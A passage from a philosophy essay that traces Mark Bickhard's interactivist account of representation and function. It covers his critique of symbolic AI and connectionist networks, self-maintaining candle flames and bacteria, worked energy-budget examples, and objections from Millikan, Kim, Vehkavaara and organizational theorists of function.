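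Other philosophers have kept the requirement and looked for different ways to meet it. Krystyna Bielecka published a Polish book on misrepresentation in 2018 whose title means *I Err, Therefore I Think*, and in 2020 she and Miłkowski published a chapter on error detection in representational mechanisms. Piekarski's *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego* describes her account of system-detectable error as based on coherence. Accounts of this kind generally look for error in conflicts among a system's own states, which a computer program could also check for. A traveller who remembers that her train leaves from platform 4, and then sees a sign that gives platform 6, can tell from her own mental states that something is wrong.

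A conflict like this shows that at least one of the two states is wrong, but not which one, and two false states can agree. The traveller's memory and her reading of the sign must also have content before they can conflict. So coherence can explain how a system detects errors in its representations, but not what makes them representations. Piekarski defends Bielecka's approach but proposes adding an "ontical" account of normativity, meaning an account of what norms are.

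Miłkowski comes closer to Bickhard on the origin of content. He cites Bickhard for the view that representations that regulate action may be the foundation of all others, but he allows that regulating an organism's action may not be enough to make something a representation.

### The verdict on artificial intelligence

Bickhard's 1993 article *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* described content as the central barrier to cognitive science and artificial intelligence. He judged the standard approaches logically incoherent and "doomed to fail". In their 1995 book, *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen argued that a single conceptual flaw ran through the field, and that many researchers had come across parts of it.

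Much AI of the time relied on symbols that programmers had written by hand. A script listed the usual steps of an event such as a restaurant meal, so that a program could infer that a customer who ate a steak had probably ordered it. A frame listed the typical features of a kind of thing. A semantic net linked symbols for concepts, such as CANARY and BIRD. Bickhard treats all of these as encodings, and his argument about Morse code applies to them with little adjustment. The programmer who types CANARY knows what a canary is, but the program would run just as well if someone replaced every word in it with a number.

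A program of this kind could learn only by recombining the symbols it had. Fodor had argued that human learning faces a similar limit. In the models of learning then available, a learner forms and confirms hypotheses, which can use only concepts the learner already has. Fodor concluded that the simplest concepts must be innate, but he was uncomfortable with this conclusion and said, "I am inclined to think that the argument has to be wrong". Bickhard agrees with Fodor about the available models, but replies that if representation could emerge in evolution, Fodor gives no reason why it could not also emerge in a brain as it learns.

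The connectionist networks of the time consisted of many simple units that passed numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Training changed the strengths until the outputs were right. Suppose a researcher sorts photographs of tomatoes into "ripe" and "unripe" and trains a network to do the same. Nobody has written a symbol for ripeness into the network, but Bickhard's notion of encoding is meant to cover non-symbolic systems too. In his terms, the network differentiates photographs as the robot's state A differentiates places, and the researcher supplies the word "ripe". The training program compares each output with the researcher's label, so the researcher, not the network, decides which outputs are wrong. Bickhard calls learning "pre-designed" when the system can't detect its own errors.

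Bickhard's verdict on networks is less secure than his verdict on scripts and frames. Dretske could say that training gave an internal state of the network its role because the state correlates with ripeness, and that the state therefore represents ripeness. So the verdict depends on Bickhard's case against Dretske, and that dispute matters again for language models.

In 1993, Bickhard claimed that nobody could build a machine with genuine representation while people understood representation so poorly, but he did not conclude that machines can't represent. On his account, a machine that represents would have to act on its surroundings, indicate how its interactions would turn out, and detect when they turned out differently. Adding more symbols or sorting inputs more accurately would not give it these abilities.

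A program can learn a board game by estimating its chance of winning before each move and correcting the estimates when the game ends. It anticipates outcomes and detects when they differ from what it anticipated, without anyone labeling the positions, so it seems to meet the requirement of system-detectable error about as well as the robot does. But a programmer decided that a win should raise the estimates and a loss should lower them, and could reverse this by changing one sign in the code. The program would then learn to lose, and it would be no worse off. For an error to be bad for the system itself, something about the system must depend on getting things right, and the argument against encodings includes no account of what that could be.

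## 1993 to 2002: the candle flame, the bacterium and the source of norms

Bickhard's answer is that some systems cease to exist if they keep getting things wrong. A program that learns to lose at a board game keeps running, but a bacterium that keeps swimming away from its food will starve. The idea and its vocabulary seem to go back to his 1993 article on representation in humans and machines. His later papers cite it for describing a candle flame as self-maintenant, and Allen and Bickhard (2011) cite it in *Normativity* for the term "recursively self-maintenant".

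### From the atom to the bacterium

Bickhard orders things by how they persist. Atoms, which need no supply of energy or matter, come first. Far-from-equilibrium processes that depend entirely on something else for their supply come next, such as Bénard cells, which depend on the stove. Chemists often study such processes in a vat that pumps keep supplying with fresh ingredients, and the reactions in the vat do nothing to keep the pumps running. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard argues that the vat shows such processes must be open to their surroundings to exist.

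A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to keep burning. Its heat melts the wax at the top of the candle, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The burning keeps the temperature high enough to ignite more vapour. Hot gas rising from the flame carries away waste and draws in fresh oxygen. The pattern of burning persists even though the atoms in the flame are constantly replaced.

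A candle flame can maintain itself only in some environments. It goes out in a vacuum or under a splash of water, and hot gas rises only where there is gravity. The flame also can't do anything different when conditions get worse, because all it can do is burn. When the wax runs low, it burns what is left and goes out. In *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard imagines a science-fiction flame that would look for a new candle at this point.

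His real example of a system with alternatives is Donald Campbell's bacterium. It keeps swimming while heading towards more sugar and tumbles when heading towards less, which turns it in a more or less random direction. Swimming up the gradient, unlike swimming down it, helps keep the bacterium alive, and the bacterium can detect which way it is heading and switch between swimming and tumbling.

This switching is called "recursive" because it maintains the bacterium's self-maintenance, much as a recursive procedure in mathematics or computing applies to itself or to its own results. The flame maintains itself by burning, but the bacterium also changes its activity when the old one would no longer sustain it. The word does not imply that the bacterium represents itself or keeps any record of earlier tumbles.

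A recursively self-maintaining system needs a way to differentiate conditions, at least two activities that help it in different conditions, and a link that switches between them. In the bacterium, the parts that do the switching must also change much more slowly than the swimming and tumbling they control. Bickhard calls such parts infrastructure, and he identifies metabolism with the work of maintaining them. He also describes a case between the flame and the bacterium, a cell that can only "burn" sulfur but does so with complex metabolic machinery. Like the flame, this cell has no alternative activities, but it has to maintain the machinery that channels its energy, which the flame does not.

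Bickhard's general word for these abilities is autonomy, which comes in degrees. The term came from the philosopher Wayne Christensen, who had independently developed similar ideas before they combined their work. *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (Christensen and Bickhard, 2002) explains autonomy by comparing a rock with a cell. Both hold together, but the process that formed the rock ended long ago, and a damaged rock does no work to repair itself. Splitting a rock produces two smaller rocks, while cutting a cell at an arbitrary point usually kills it, because the cut stops the processes that were holding it together. Christensen and Bickhard also count species and cities as autonomous, since they generate the conditions for their own existence.

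Bickhard describes degrees of autonomy as a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. For example, one plant may adjust to cold but not drought, and another to drought but not cold. In *A process-based model for an interactive ontology*, the Australian philosopher Richard Campbell (2009) replaces this ordering with a series of either-or divisions. He first separates persistent processes from fleeting ones, then energy wells from far-from-equilibrium systems. He bases further divisions on self-maintenance and error detection, ending with self-conscious beings and their institutions. This makes each boundary sharper, but it loses Bickhard's idea that a system can be autonomous in some respects and not in others.

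### A bacterium on a budget

Bickhard states his definitions in words. They can also be put in symbols, though the notation here is not his. For each activity *a* that a system can perform, let E(a) be the set of environments in which doing *a* helps the system persist. A candle flame has one activity, and it is self-maintenant as long as its environment belongs to E(burning). A recursively self-maintenant system has several activities, a detector *d* whose state depends on the environment *e*, and a rule *r* that picks an activity for each state of the detector. It then maintains itself in the set of environments

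R = { e : e is in E( r(d(e)) ) }

A system with a detector and a rule for choosing among its activities can maintain itself in the environments where the activity it picks helps it do so. The system is recursively self-maintenant if no single activity would help in all of those environments. The detector and the rule can't add an environment that none of the activities suits, so a bacterium in water without sugar will starve however well it switches.

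A made-up example shows how switching between swimming and tumbling helps. Suppose a bacterium starts with 5 units of energy. Each step uses 1 unit, and each step of swimming up the gradient brings in 2. Its initial heading leads up the gradient for the first three steps but not after that. A bacterium that can only swim straight stays on this heading, while one that detects the change spends step 4 tumbling and then heads up the gradient again.

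| After step | Reserve of the bacterium that only swims | Reserve of the bacterium that tumbles at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 14 |

After step 4 the two reserves are equal, because a tumble uses as much energy as a wasted stroke and brings in just as little. The tumble's benefit appears only in the steps that follow. Whether an activity is in E(a) therefore depends on the period considered, which Bickhard's definition of a contribution to persistence does not specify. The benefit also depends on luck. If the second bacterium needed *n* tumbles to find a good heading, it would have 16 − 2n units after step 11, and with eight tumbles it would do no better than the first.

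The detector and the switch also need upkeep. If this took half a unit per step, the tumbling bacterium would still have 8.5 units after step 11. If the heading had stayed good throughout, it would have had 10.5 units, compared with 16 for a bacterium without the detector and switch. The ladder ranks systems by the range of conditions they can cope with, and a system higher up may well do worse than a simpler one where conditions never change.

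### Serving a function and having a function

On Bickhard's definition, the tumble at step 4 serves a function because it helps the bacterium persist. Functions are always relative to a system, so a parasite's heart serves a function for the parasite but may be dysfunctional for the host.

People also say that a heart *has* the function of pumping, even when it pumps badly or has stopped. Bickhard explains this by what the body's processes depend on. Cells get food and oxygen only if a suitable fluid, such as blood, circulates, and blood circulates only if something in the heart's position pumps it. The rest of the body therefore needs a pump there to work as it does, and Bickhard calls this dependence a functional presupposition. The heart has the function of pumping because the rest of the body presupposes that it pumps. A failing heart keeps this function as long as the body still depends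 on it, which is why we can say that it is malfunctioning. By the same reasoning, a mechanical pump that a surgeon puts in the heart's place would have the function too.

A part can serve a function without having that function. Christensen and Bickhard give the example of calf muscles, which help move blood up the legs when a person walks. Without this help, passengers who sit still through a long flight can develop clots. The thumping of the heart also serves a function if it leads a doctor to a faulty valve in time, but nothing in the body presupposes that a doctor will hear it, so the heart does not have the function of making it. Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions of this kind challenge his account.

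Christensen and Bickhard describe this dependence more precisely. Suppose an autonomous system consists of three processes, A, B and C. A can operate only while B stays within one range and C within another, and B and C have similar requirements. All three also need conditions outside the system to stay within certain limits. In this framework, a dysfunction is an unmet requirement. If a heart stops, the basic dysfunction is that the cells no longer get the transport they need.

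This lets us judge how serious a failure is by asking what else depends on the process that failed. Everything in the body depends on the metabolism of its cells, which ends soon after the heart stops. A short-sighted monkey may have trouble finding fruit or noticing a predator, but it can often compensate by relying more on hearing and staying close to its group.

### The lion without ancestors

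Most philosophers who try to explain biological function appeal to history, as Millikan does. On this etiological account, a kidney has the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured earlier kidneys for doing so. This explains why animals have kidneys. It also explains how a kidney can malfunction, since a kidney that filters nothing still has that function if it descends from kidneys that spread because they filtered.

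Millikan herself described a strange consequence of the etiological account. If a lion sprang into existence in a room and happened to match a zoo lion molecule for molecule, its heart would pump and its kidneys would filter. But none of its organs would have a function, because it would have no ancestors. Millikan accepts this result.

Bickhard concedes that a theory with strange consequences can still be true, but he thinks this consequence reveals a deeper fault. The two lions are in the same physical state, so they will behave in the same way, even though only one of them has functions in Millikan's sense. Having such functions therefore makes no difference to what a lion does, and philosophers call a property without effects epiphenomenal. Bickhard concludes that Millikan has not explained function as something that has effects in nature.

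Etiologists can accept that functions have no effects of their own without treating this as a fault. *Functions and populations*, which defends the etiological account, compares functions to other historical properties, such as being someone's sibling or being an igneous rock. A chemist's perfect copy of a lump of granite would not be igneous, because it never cooled from magma, and geologists do not count this against the term. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists can use selected functions to explain how a body works now, even though these functions lack the relevant causal power.

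The lions therefore don't refute the etiological account, and Christensen and Bickhard come close to admitting this. They grant that many sciences cite causes in the distant past, and that the force of the objection depends on whether one thinks functions should be causal properties. Bickhard has a particular reason to think they should be, because he wants to explain how an error can be bad for the animal that makes it. The new lion will die if its heart stops, just as the lion in the zoo will.

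The objection also has a realistic version. When a mutation first gives an organism a useful new organ, selection has not yet acted on it. On the etiological account the organ therefore has no function, even though it already does what will later be its function. *Selection is Inescapable*, which defends selection as the basis of function, reports that Dong and Piccinini have recently made a similar point about new mutations and new artifacts.

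One reply is that Millikan's theory already covers many new things. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that critics overlook Millikan's notion of a derived function, which something new can inherit from the older mechanism that produced it. For example, a chameleon may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever shown, and the pattern has the function of hiding the animal because selection favoured the mechanism that makes such patterns. This works well for things that an organism learns or produces during its life. It does not obviously help with the first mutation, because selection did not favour a mechanism for making such copying errors in the genes. An etiologist can hold that even a little selection confers a function, but the first organism with the new organ comes before any selection for it. The remaining option is to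 call the organ useful but deny that it has a function yet.

Christensen and Bickhard think this option makes the account inconsistent. Selection can favour the organ only if it is already useful, and to call something useful is to say that it is good in some way. So the etiological account relies on a norm to explain where norms come from.

This charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because it assumes Bickhard's view that a contribution to survival is already a norm, which the other side disputes. A biologist can describe the first stage of selection without the word "useful", by saying that organisms with the new organ leave more offspring than those without it. *Functions and populations* also uses "normative" in a modest sense, calling a function normative only because a trait can fail to perform it. In this sense the new organ's effect is not normative, because there is not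 yet anything for it to fail at.

Christensen and Bickhard are more persuasive about parts that do many things. Acetylcholine, a signalling molecule, makes skeletal muscle contract but slows and weakens the heartbeat. Losing one of such a molecule's many effects might make little difference to selection, so it is hard to show that selection favoured the molecule for each effect separately. Millikan has suggested that an effect counts as a function if another part uses it and selection favoured that part for using it. Christensen and Bickhard reply that the second part may also do many things, so the same question arises about what selection favoured it for.

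They accept that history may help to explain what it is for a part to have a function, and criticise only its use as the foundation. The etiological account is strongest at explaining why a part exists, and theirs at explaining what the part does for the organism now.

Christensen and Bickhard also had to defend their definition of autonomy against a charge of circularity. In the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control systems, tried to explain goal-directed behaviour by feedback mechanisms, but then described those mechanisms as regulating towards a goal. Christensen and Bickhard reply that autonomy combines two conditions that can occur separately. A rock holds together without doing any work, and many processes do work that doesn't hold them together. Neither condition mentions a norm, so the definition isn't circular. This doesn't explain why holding together should set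 a standard. Bickhard denies that stability is good in itself and claims only that functions arise in relation to it. One of the main points his critics dispute is whether a candle flame has norms.

### What Bickhard says to Hume and Kim

Bickhard objected to Hume's argument by saying that a reader can't always replace a new word with the words that define it. He had in mind implicit definitions, and his main example was the work of the German mathematician David Hilbert, who treated the axioms of geometry as defining "point" and "line" by the relations between them.

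A toy version has two axioms: any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines share exactly one point. Three friends satisfy these axioms if each friend counts as a point and each pair of friends counts as a line. Any two friends make up exactly one pair, and any two pairs have exactly one friend in common. The three corners and three sides of a triangle also satisfy the axioms. No phrase could replace "point", because the axioms specify only how points and lines relate to one another.

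Beth's theorem states that implicit definitions can define no more than explicit ones, and some philosophers take this as a reason to ignore implicit definitions. Bickhard replies that the theorem holds for one standard kind of logic with infinite models, and that implicit definitions can be more powerful when the models are finite. He adds a version for processes, in which an interaction implicitly defines the class of environments where it would reach completion. The set E(a) is much like such a class. Swimming implicitly defines the headings on which it helps, though the bacterium contains no description of them.

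Bickhard says that his answer to Hume removes an obstacle but does not show how to get norms from facts. However, his definition of serving a function appears to be an ordinary explicit one. To serve a function is to contribute to the persistence of a far-from-equilibrium process, and a reader can substitute that phrase wherever "serve a function" occurs. The result is a statement about energy and survival that contains no "ought". He could reply that the norm is just this fact, or that implicit definition comes in later, when an activity picks out the conditions it presupposes. The first reply would make the norm very modest, and the second would mean that his answer to Hume applies more clearly to representation than to function.

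The other obstacle is an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the world consists of tiny particles and everything that happens results from their interactions, then a flame has no effects beyond those of its particles. Any extra effects would mean that the physics of the particles is incomplete, which few scientists would accept. So anything that seems to emerge at a higher level either has no effects of its own or breaks the laws of physics. Kim was mainly concerned with minds, but the argument applies equally to hearts and flames.

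Bickhard agrees that Kim's conclusion follows but rejects the assumption that the world is made of particles. According to quantum field theory, the world consists of fields that are always active. What physicists call particles are features of those fields that come in whole units, much as a guitar string vibrates in a whole number of half-waves. He regards fields as processes, and a process can exist only if it is organised in some way. Kim treats organisation as the setting in which particles act. Bickhard argues that if everything that has effects is organised, organisation can have effects, and a new kind of organisation can have new ones. Bickhard (2004) reads both Hume's argument and Kim's as refuting their own assumptions.

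The physics alone does not settle the matter, because someone who shares Kim's view can give up particles and say that the smallest field processes, with all the relations between them, determine what every flame does. Richard Campbell replies that many of the patterns that matter are too large to appear at the finest scale, and that there is no smallest process because space and time are continuous. But a pattern can be large and still follow entirely from small-scale events and their arrangement, as the shape of a sand dune does. Bickhard has shown that Kim can't simply assume that organisation has no effects, but he has not shown that a flame does anything beyond what the laws for its parts determine.

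The ladder itself does not depend on any of this. A person who believes that the world consists of particles can accept that a flame goes out in a sealed jar while the glass lasts for centuries, and that a bacterium, unlike a flame, can switch activities, because these are matters of thermodynamics and biology. Bickhard does need an answer to Kim in his dispute with Millikan. If only the smallest things have effects, then a heart's contribution to survival has no effects of its own, and functions are as epiphenomenal on his account as on hers.

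## 2002 to 2009: how self-maintenance is meant to ground representation

In several papers of the 2000s, most fully in 2009, Bickhard tried to show how a contribution to survival could become a claim about the world that might be mistaken. He needed this step to connect his account of function to his account of representation, because something can have a function without representing anything. A kidney that filters blood helps keep an animal alive, for example, but the filtering isn't true or false of anything.

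### From presupposition to truth

The argument of Bickhard's 2009 paper runs roughly as follows:

1. A recursively self-maintenant system persists partly through what it does in its surroundings. An activity serves its function when it helps the system persist.
2. Each activity helps in some environments and not in others. Swimming feeds a bacterium that is heading towards more sugar and wastes the energy of one that is heading towards less.
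3. A system that starts an activity therefore presupposes that its present environment is one of those where the activity helps. Nothing inside the system has to state this.
4. The presupposition can be true or false, depending on the environment.
5. The system is also ready for the interaction to go in certain ways. If it goes outside that range, the anticipation has failed, and it has failed for the system itself, because the mismatch occurs in the system's own processes.
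6. None of these steps assumes an earlier representation. So something with a truth value can arise in a system that represented nothing before.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Bickhard had already argued that the cells of the body presuppose a pump where the heart is, and here he extends the idea to conditions outside the organism. The word "presuppose" is a little misleading. Someone who says that her brother has stopped smoking presupposes that he used to smoke, and could say so if asked. A bacterium doesn't presuppose anything in that way. It needs certain conditions, and needing a condition may not amount to claiming that it holds.

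Needing something can't be enough to represent it. A candle flame needs oxygen, and burning sustains it only where there is some, yet Bickhard doesn't conclude that the flame represents the air as containing oxygen. The bacterium differs because it begins one activity when it could have begun another, depending on what it detects. Bickhard describes this as an implicit predication, as if the bacterium had classed its present environment as suitable for swimming. The description has some justification. Unlike the flame, which burns wherever it can, the bacterium sorts its surroundings by swimming in some places and tumbling in others, and this sorting can match or fail to match what actually helps it.

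Bickhard also appeals to an older sense of "true", which he takes from Richard Campbell's history of the concept. A person can be true to a promise, and in the same sense an activity that helps a system persist is true to the system's nature. This makes the vocabulary less strange but doesn't strengthen the argument much, because being true to something is different from being true of it. A friend can be true, for example, without correctly describing anything. The predication therefore has to supply the second kind of truth on its own.

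The papers differ on how much a system presupposes. *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* mentions the conditions that make an activity likely to help, whereas in 2009 Bickhard writes of the anticipation that it will in fact help. If an amoeba eats a bacterium that is swimming towards real sugar, the bacterium's anticipation was false on the 2009 wording but probably true on the earlier one, since swimming towards sugar usually helps. The earlier wording seems to give the more sensible verdict, but Bickhard doesn't say what determines the range of cases that "usually" covers.

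### The arc and its centre

Bickhard claims that the minimal case, a system like the bacterium, meets all five conditions he had used to criticize rival accounts: system-detectable error, access to content, comparison of content with its object, an internal relation between representation and content, and emergence.

The internal relation is the same kind as that between an arc and the centre of its circle. The arc's curve determines where the centre is, so nobody has to assign it.

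Bickhard argues that an activity has presuppositions in the way that an arc of a circle has a centre. What a bacterium is and what swimming does for it determine the class of environments in which swimming helps, so nobody has to assign that class to the swimming. The class depends on the kind of bacterium. Two bacteria could have the same receptors and propellers, while only one could digest a certain sugar. Their movements would be identical but would presuppose different things. Bickhard allows for this when he writes that no agent "of this kind" could engage in the activity without the same presuppositions.

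The minimal case therefore meets this condition, but the condition is fairly easy to meet. A key's shape determines which locks it will turn, and the key couldn't have that shape without fitting those locks, but it doesn't represent them. The arc also shows that an internal relation to something doesn't guarantee access to it, since the arc's centre may lie far off the edge of the paper.

Bickhard argues separately that the content is accessible, because the system's readiness for an interaction is a state of the system that its other processes can use. This is true of the readiness. But in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, he identifies content with the presupposed conditions that support swimming, such as digestible sugar up ahead, and these are mostly outside the bacterium. The bacterium then has access to its readiness and an internal relation to its presuppositions, but his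 argument requires the content to be both accessible and internally related to the system.

Comparison raises a similar difficulty. In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard grants the sceptic that a system can't compare its content with the world, but replies that it can check the consequences. Checking consequences inside the system takes only a process that runs differently when the interaction goes differently, whereas checking consequences in the world would take another representation and restart the regress. For example, a woman going downstairs in the dark might expect one more step than there is. When her foot meets the floor too soon, she notices the mistake without having to picture the staircase.

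This is probably the best part of Bickhard's answer to the sceptic, but it weakens his condition that the system be able to compare its content with whatever it represents. The woman compares how she expected the movement to feel with how it did feel. A wrong expectation about stairs usually leads to a jolt, but if a thick doormat lay where she expected the step, she might notice nothing.

Bickhard counts a bacterium that detects it is swimming down a sugar gradient as a very simple case of error detection. But the bacterium's switch exists to handle both conditions, with falling sugar setting off tumbling just as rising sugar sets off swimming, and Bickhard himself notes in 2009 that detection is not representation. The robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, indicated that it would end in state B and then ended in A. It is not obvious that the bacterium indicates any expected outcome in this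 way.

Self-maintenance contributes to the argument by distinguishing interruptions that are failures from those that aren't. A defender could say that the swimming itself is the expectation, since it lasts only while the sugar rises, and that its interruption is the failure. But a kettle also stops heating when its sensor changes state, and that change marks success, so the switch alone isn't enough to identify a failure. The bacterium's interruption counts as a failure because swimming down the gradient wastes energy.

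If the other conditions hold, the minimal case easily meets the remaining one, emergence, because a bacterium's receptors and propellers are ordinary chemistry, and evolution could assemble them without any representation to start from. This implies that every living cell with a switch of this kind represents something. Bickhard accepts this, and remarks that such representation "doesn't look much like familiar representation".

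### A gradient of false sugar

Suppose a bacterium swims in water that contains no sugar, only a substance that fits its sugar receptors but that it can't digest. The bacterium is heading towards a higher concentration of this substance. As before, it starts with 5 units of energy, uses 1 per step, and gains 2 from each stroke towards real sugar.

| After step | Detector | Reserve in real sugar | Reserve in false sugar |
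|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rising | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | rising | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | rising | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | rising | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | rising | 10 | 0 |

The detector responds the same way to both kinds of water, so under the rule the bacterium swims every time. Even if there were real sugar a short distance to one side, nothing would make it tumble.

On Bickhard's account, a bacterium that swims in response to false sugar has represented its environment falsely, because starting to swim presupposed that swimming would help there, and it didn't. This is a point in his favour, since a theory on which the receptor state represents whatever causes it would imply that the state now represents sugar-or-false-sugar and is correct.

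But the bacterium detects no error. Its receptors stay active and its flagella keep turning, as they do when swimming succeeds. It later starves, but once dead it can't detect anything. The interaction stays within the range the bacterium is ready for but still fails to sustain it.

Functional failure and failed anticipation are therefore different. In the earlier notation, E(a) is the set of environments where the activity *a* helps the system persist. Let P(a) be the set of environments where *a* goes in a way the system is ready for. An environment with false sugar belongs to P(swimming) but not to E(swimming). Conversely, a bacterium may be swimming away from a poison it has no receptor for, in a direction where the sugar concentration falls. Swimming is then saving its life, but its sugar reading drops and it tumbles.

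Bickhard treats the two as one. In one paragraph of the 2009 paper, he describes the anticipation first as an anticipation that the activity will help maintain the system, and then as one that the interaction will go as anticipated. When he derives representation in that paper and in *Interactive Knowing*, he doesn't discuss a case like the false sugar. The closest he comes is an example he uses against Fodor, in which a poison molecule docks on a nerve cell because it mimics the right messenger. He says that this mistake is at best functional, not representational. False sugar docks on a bacterium in the same way, so he needs to explain why the bacterium's mistake should be of a different kind. He could say that the bacterium goes on to act in its surroundings for its own sake, while the nerve cell's response serves the animal. That would explain why the bacterium's mistake is worse for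 it, but it wouldn't show that the bacterium has any better means of detecting the mistake.

If E alone determines what the bacterium represents, survival sets the standard of truth, as Bickhard wants, but the bacterium can't access the content that makes it wrong, which was Bickhard's own objection to Millikan. If P alone determines it, the bacterium was right until it starved, so its survival would have nothing to do with truth, and a robot vacuum cleaner would represent as well as any living thing.

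The natural remedy is to use both and treat a surprise inside the system as a fallible sign that the activity isn't helping. In most water, rising readings do go with food, because bacteria whose readings often rose without food left few descendants. The match between P and E therefore seems to depend on the kind of history that Bickhard wanted to keep out of the foundations. He can fairly reply that history explains how the match came about, while the match itself is a fact about bacteria and water today. But it holds only in most water. In a lake full of false sugar, rising readings would almost never go with food, even though nothing in the bacterium would be different.

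Bickhard requires only that a system sometimes detect its errors, so one kind of undetected error doesn't refute him. But it does show that truth and the detection of falsehood have different sources, since survival sets the standard for truth and any detection of error comes from the system's readiness for a certain course of interaction.

### An alarm and a thermostat

Vehkavaara (2003) discusses nearly the same case in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, a paper from biosemiotics, the study of living things as users of signs. He imagines saccharin blocking the receptors of a bacterium, which keeps swimming as if toward glucose. The bacterium would starve, he says, if it had no other way to get energy. But a cell that runs short of glucose begins to make cyclic AMP, a small molecule that many cells use as a signal. Vehkavaara suggests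 that cyclic AMP originally bound to the sites on the cell's proteins where its energy carrier, ATP, normally binds, which would have slowed the cell's energy use and gained it time. Later bacteria came to use cyclic AMP as an alarm that prompts them to produce the enzymes for digesting other sugars.

He calls this a somewhat speculative story about evolution, but his point requires only a second detector that responds to the state of the cell rather than the water outside. Suppose our bacterium tumbles whenever its reserve has dropped three steps in a row. In false sugar, this detector triggers after step 3, with 2 units left, and the tumble at step 4 leaves 1. If the new heading leads to real sugar, the reserve rises to 2 units at step 5. Otherwise, the bacterium dies at that step.

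So a slightly more complicated bacterium can sometimes correct the error. But it detects that its reserve is falling, not that its receptors gave a false signal. A bacterium with a leaking membrane might detect the same drop on its way to real sugar, and tumbling would then be the mistake. More detectors would bring P closer to E, but each of them can also give a false signal. Vehkavaara quotes Bickhard as saying, in 1998, that a system's failure to reach its goal is itself an internal condition, so the system can use information about it. That holds for a goal such as a certain body temperature, but it can't hold for survival, because a system that has failed to survive has no internal conditions to use.

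Vehkavaara requires less of the goals than Bickhard does. He agrees that any process that keeps itself going far from equilibrium has a "natural self-interest", even a flame, which serves its interest without trying to. But he thinks representation needs only some goal, which may belong to somebody else. A thermostat has a sensor that ends in one of two states and a heater that goes on or off accordingly, so he counts it as representing, although the goal is its owner's and the thermostat would last just as long if it did nothing. In his view, a bacterium represents in the same way, but the goal it serves is its own. Vehkavaara admits that this may look like an overgeneralisation, but he welcomes it because it lets engineers treat robots as systems that represent without calling them alive.

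His thermostat is a clear case of P without E. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. The thermostat is working as it should, but the people in the room notice the cold. Bickhard's account requires the standard to be the system's own, so the thermostat would fall short. Vehkavaara's division has the advantage of distinguishing the two elements that the false sugar case separates.

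Vehkavaara also thinks the simplest representations have no object, although in Peirce's theory every sign has one. A thermostat, for example, distinguishes two types of surroundings but has no access to temperature as such. If bacteria are equally simple, which he leaves open, then the starving bacterium's error is only to treat its surroundings as a place for swimming. It doesn't mistake saccharin for glucose, because neither is an object for it. More complex animals can represent objects because they can pick out what stays constant across many possible interactions, as the child does with the toy block. Vehkavaara says only these animals have an *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as it appears to a species.

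Around 2000, Christensen and Cliff Hooker, a philosopher at the University of Newcastle in Australia, approached the subject through what they called self-directed anticipative learning, in which a system uses its anticipations to decide how to interact, then uses the results to improve both its anticipations and its ways of finding things out. A young fox that pounces and misses may learn to aim further ahead and to listen longer before it jumps. An animal like this could notice that a sweet food leaves it hungry and come to expect less from sweetness. The false-sugar bacterium cannot do this, since no single bacterium in the example learns anything. This suggests that a gap between P and E matters most for simple creatures with fixed responses, which are also the creatures on which Bickhard bases his derivation.

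### What the 2024 restatement calls content

*Beyond the mirror* treats the anticipated interaction as explicit content and what that interaction presupposes about the world as implicit content. This gives a sensible description of the false sugar case. The bacterium's explicit content is correct, since swimming will go on as usual, but its implicit content, that swimming will sustain it here, is false.

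However, the division doesn't restore the claim that content is accessible. According to the article, content about the world is implicit, and a creature can represent such presuppositions explicitly only at the second level of knowing, which a bacterium never reaches.

The article also defines representation without mentioning survival. An anticipation is true if the interaction succeeds and false if it fails, and someone who reaches for a broken cup has failed at something even though her life doesn't depend on it. Bickhard can reply that a person's small successes and failures matter because they belong to a system that has to keep itself going. But then any one anticipation is only indirectly connected to survival, and the 2009 derivation covers only the simplest cases because it starts from activities that themselves help the system persist.

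## 2005 to 2026: objections from rival theories of function, life and mind

Bickhard's account of representation rests on his definition of serving a function, under which even the heat of a candle flame serves one. Many people find this definition too broad, since nobody who sees a draught put out a candle thinks that something in the candle has malfunctioned.

### Does a flame have functions?

The definition covers more than flames. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard counts contributions to a far-from-equilibrium process as functional whether they come from inside or outside it, so a stove serves a function for the Bénard cells in the pan. Christensen and Bickhard mention the howl of a public-address system, which starts when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and then sustains itself. They point out that the amplifier does almost all the work of sustaining the howl, whereas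 a living cell has its own machinery for converting energy and coping with disturbances. The howl is therefore much less interesting than a living cell, but it still helps itself persist, as the definition requires.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, agree with the interactivist account that a flame maintains itself. They also grant it norms of a sort, because the flame will go out unless its combustion continues in a certain way. But they deny that anything in a flame has a function.

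Their central term is organizational closure, which means that a process helps maintain the conditions it depends on, as combustion does in a candle. They say functions also require differentiation, meaning the system produces distinct parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. A flame contains many kinds of molecules, but they all contribute to a single pattern. In a cell, the membrane stops the chemicals inside from drifting apart, while the DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

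On this account, a trait such as an organ has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait helps to maintain the organization of the system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces distinct parts that contribute in distinct ways.

A beating heart meets all three. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function, because the body does not make it. A heart that has stopped is dysfunctional, because the body made it but it no longer helps to maintain the body.

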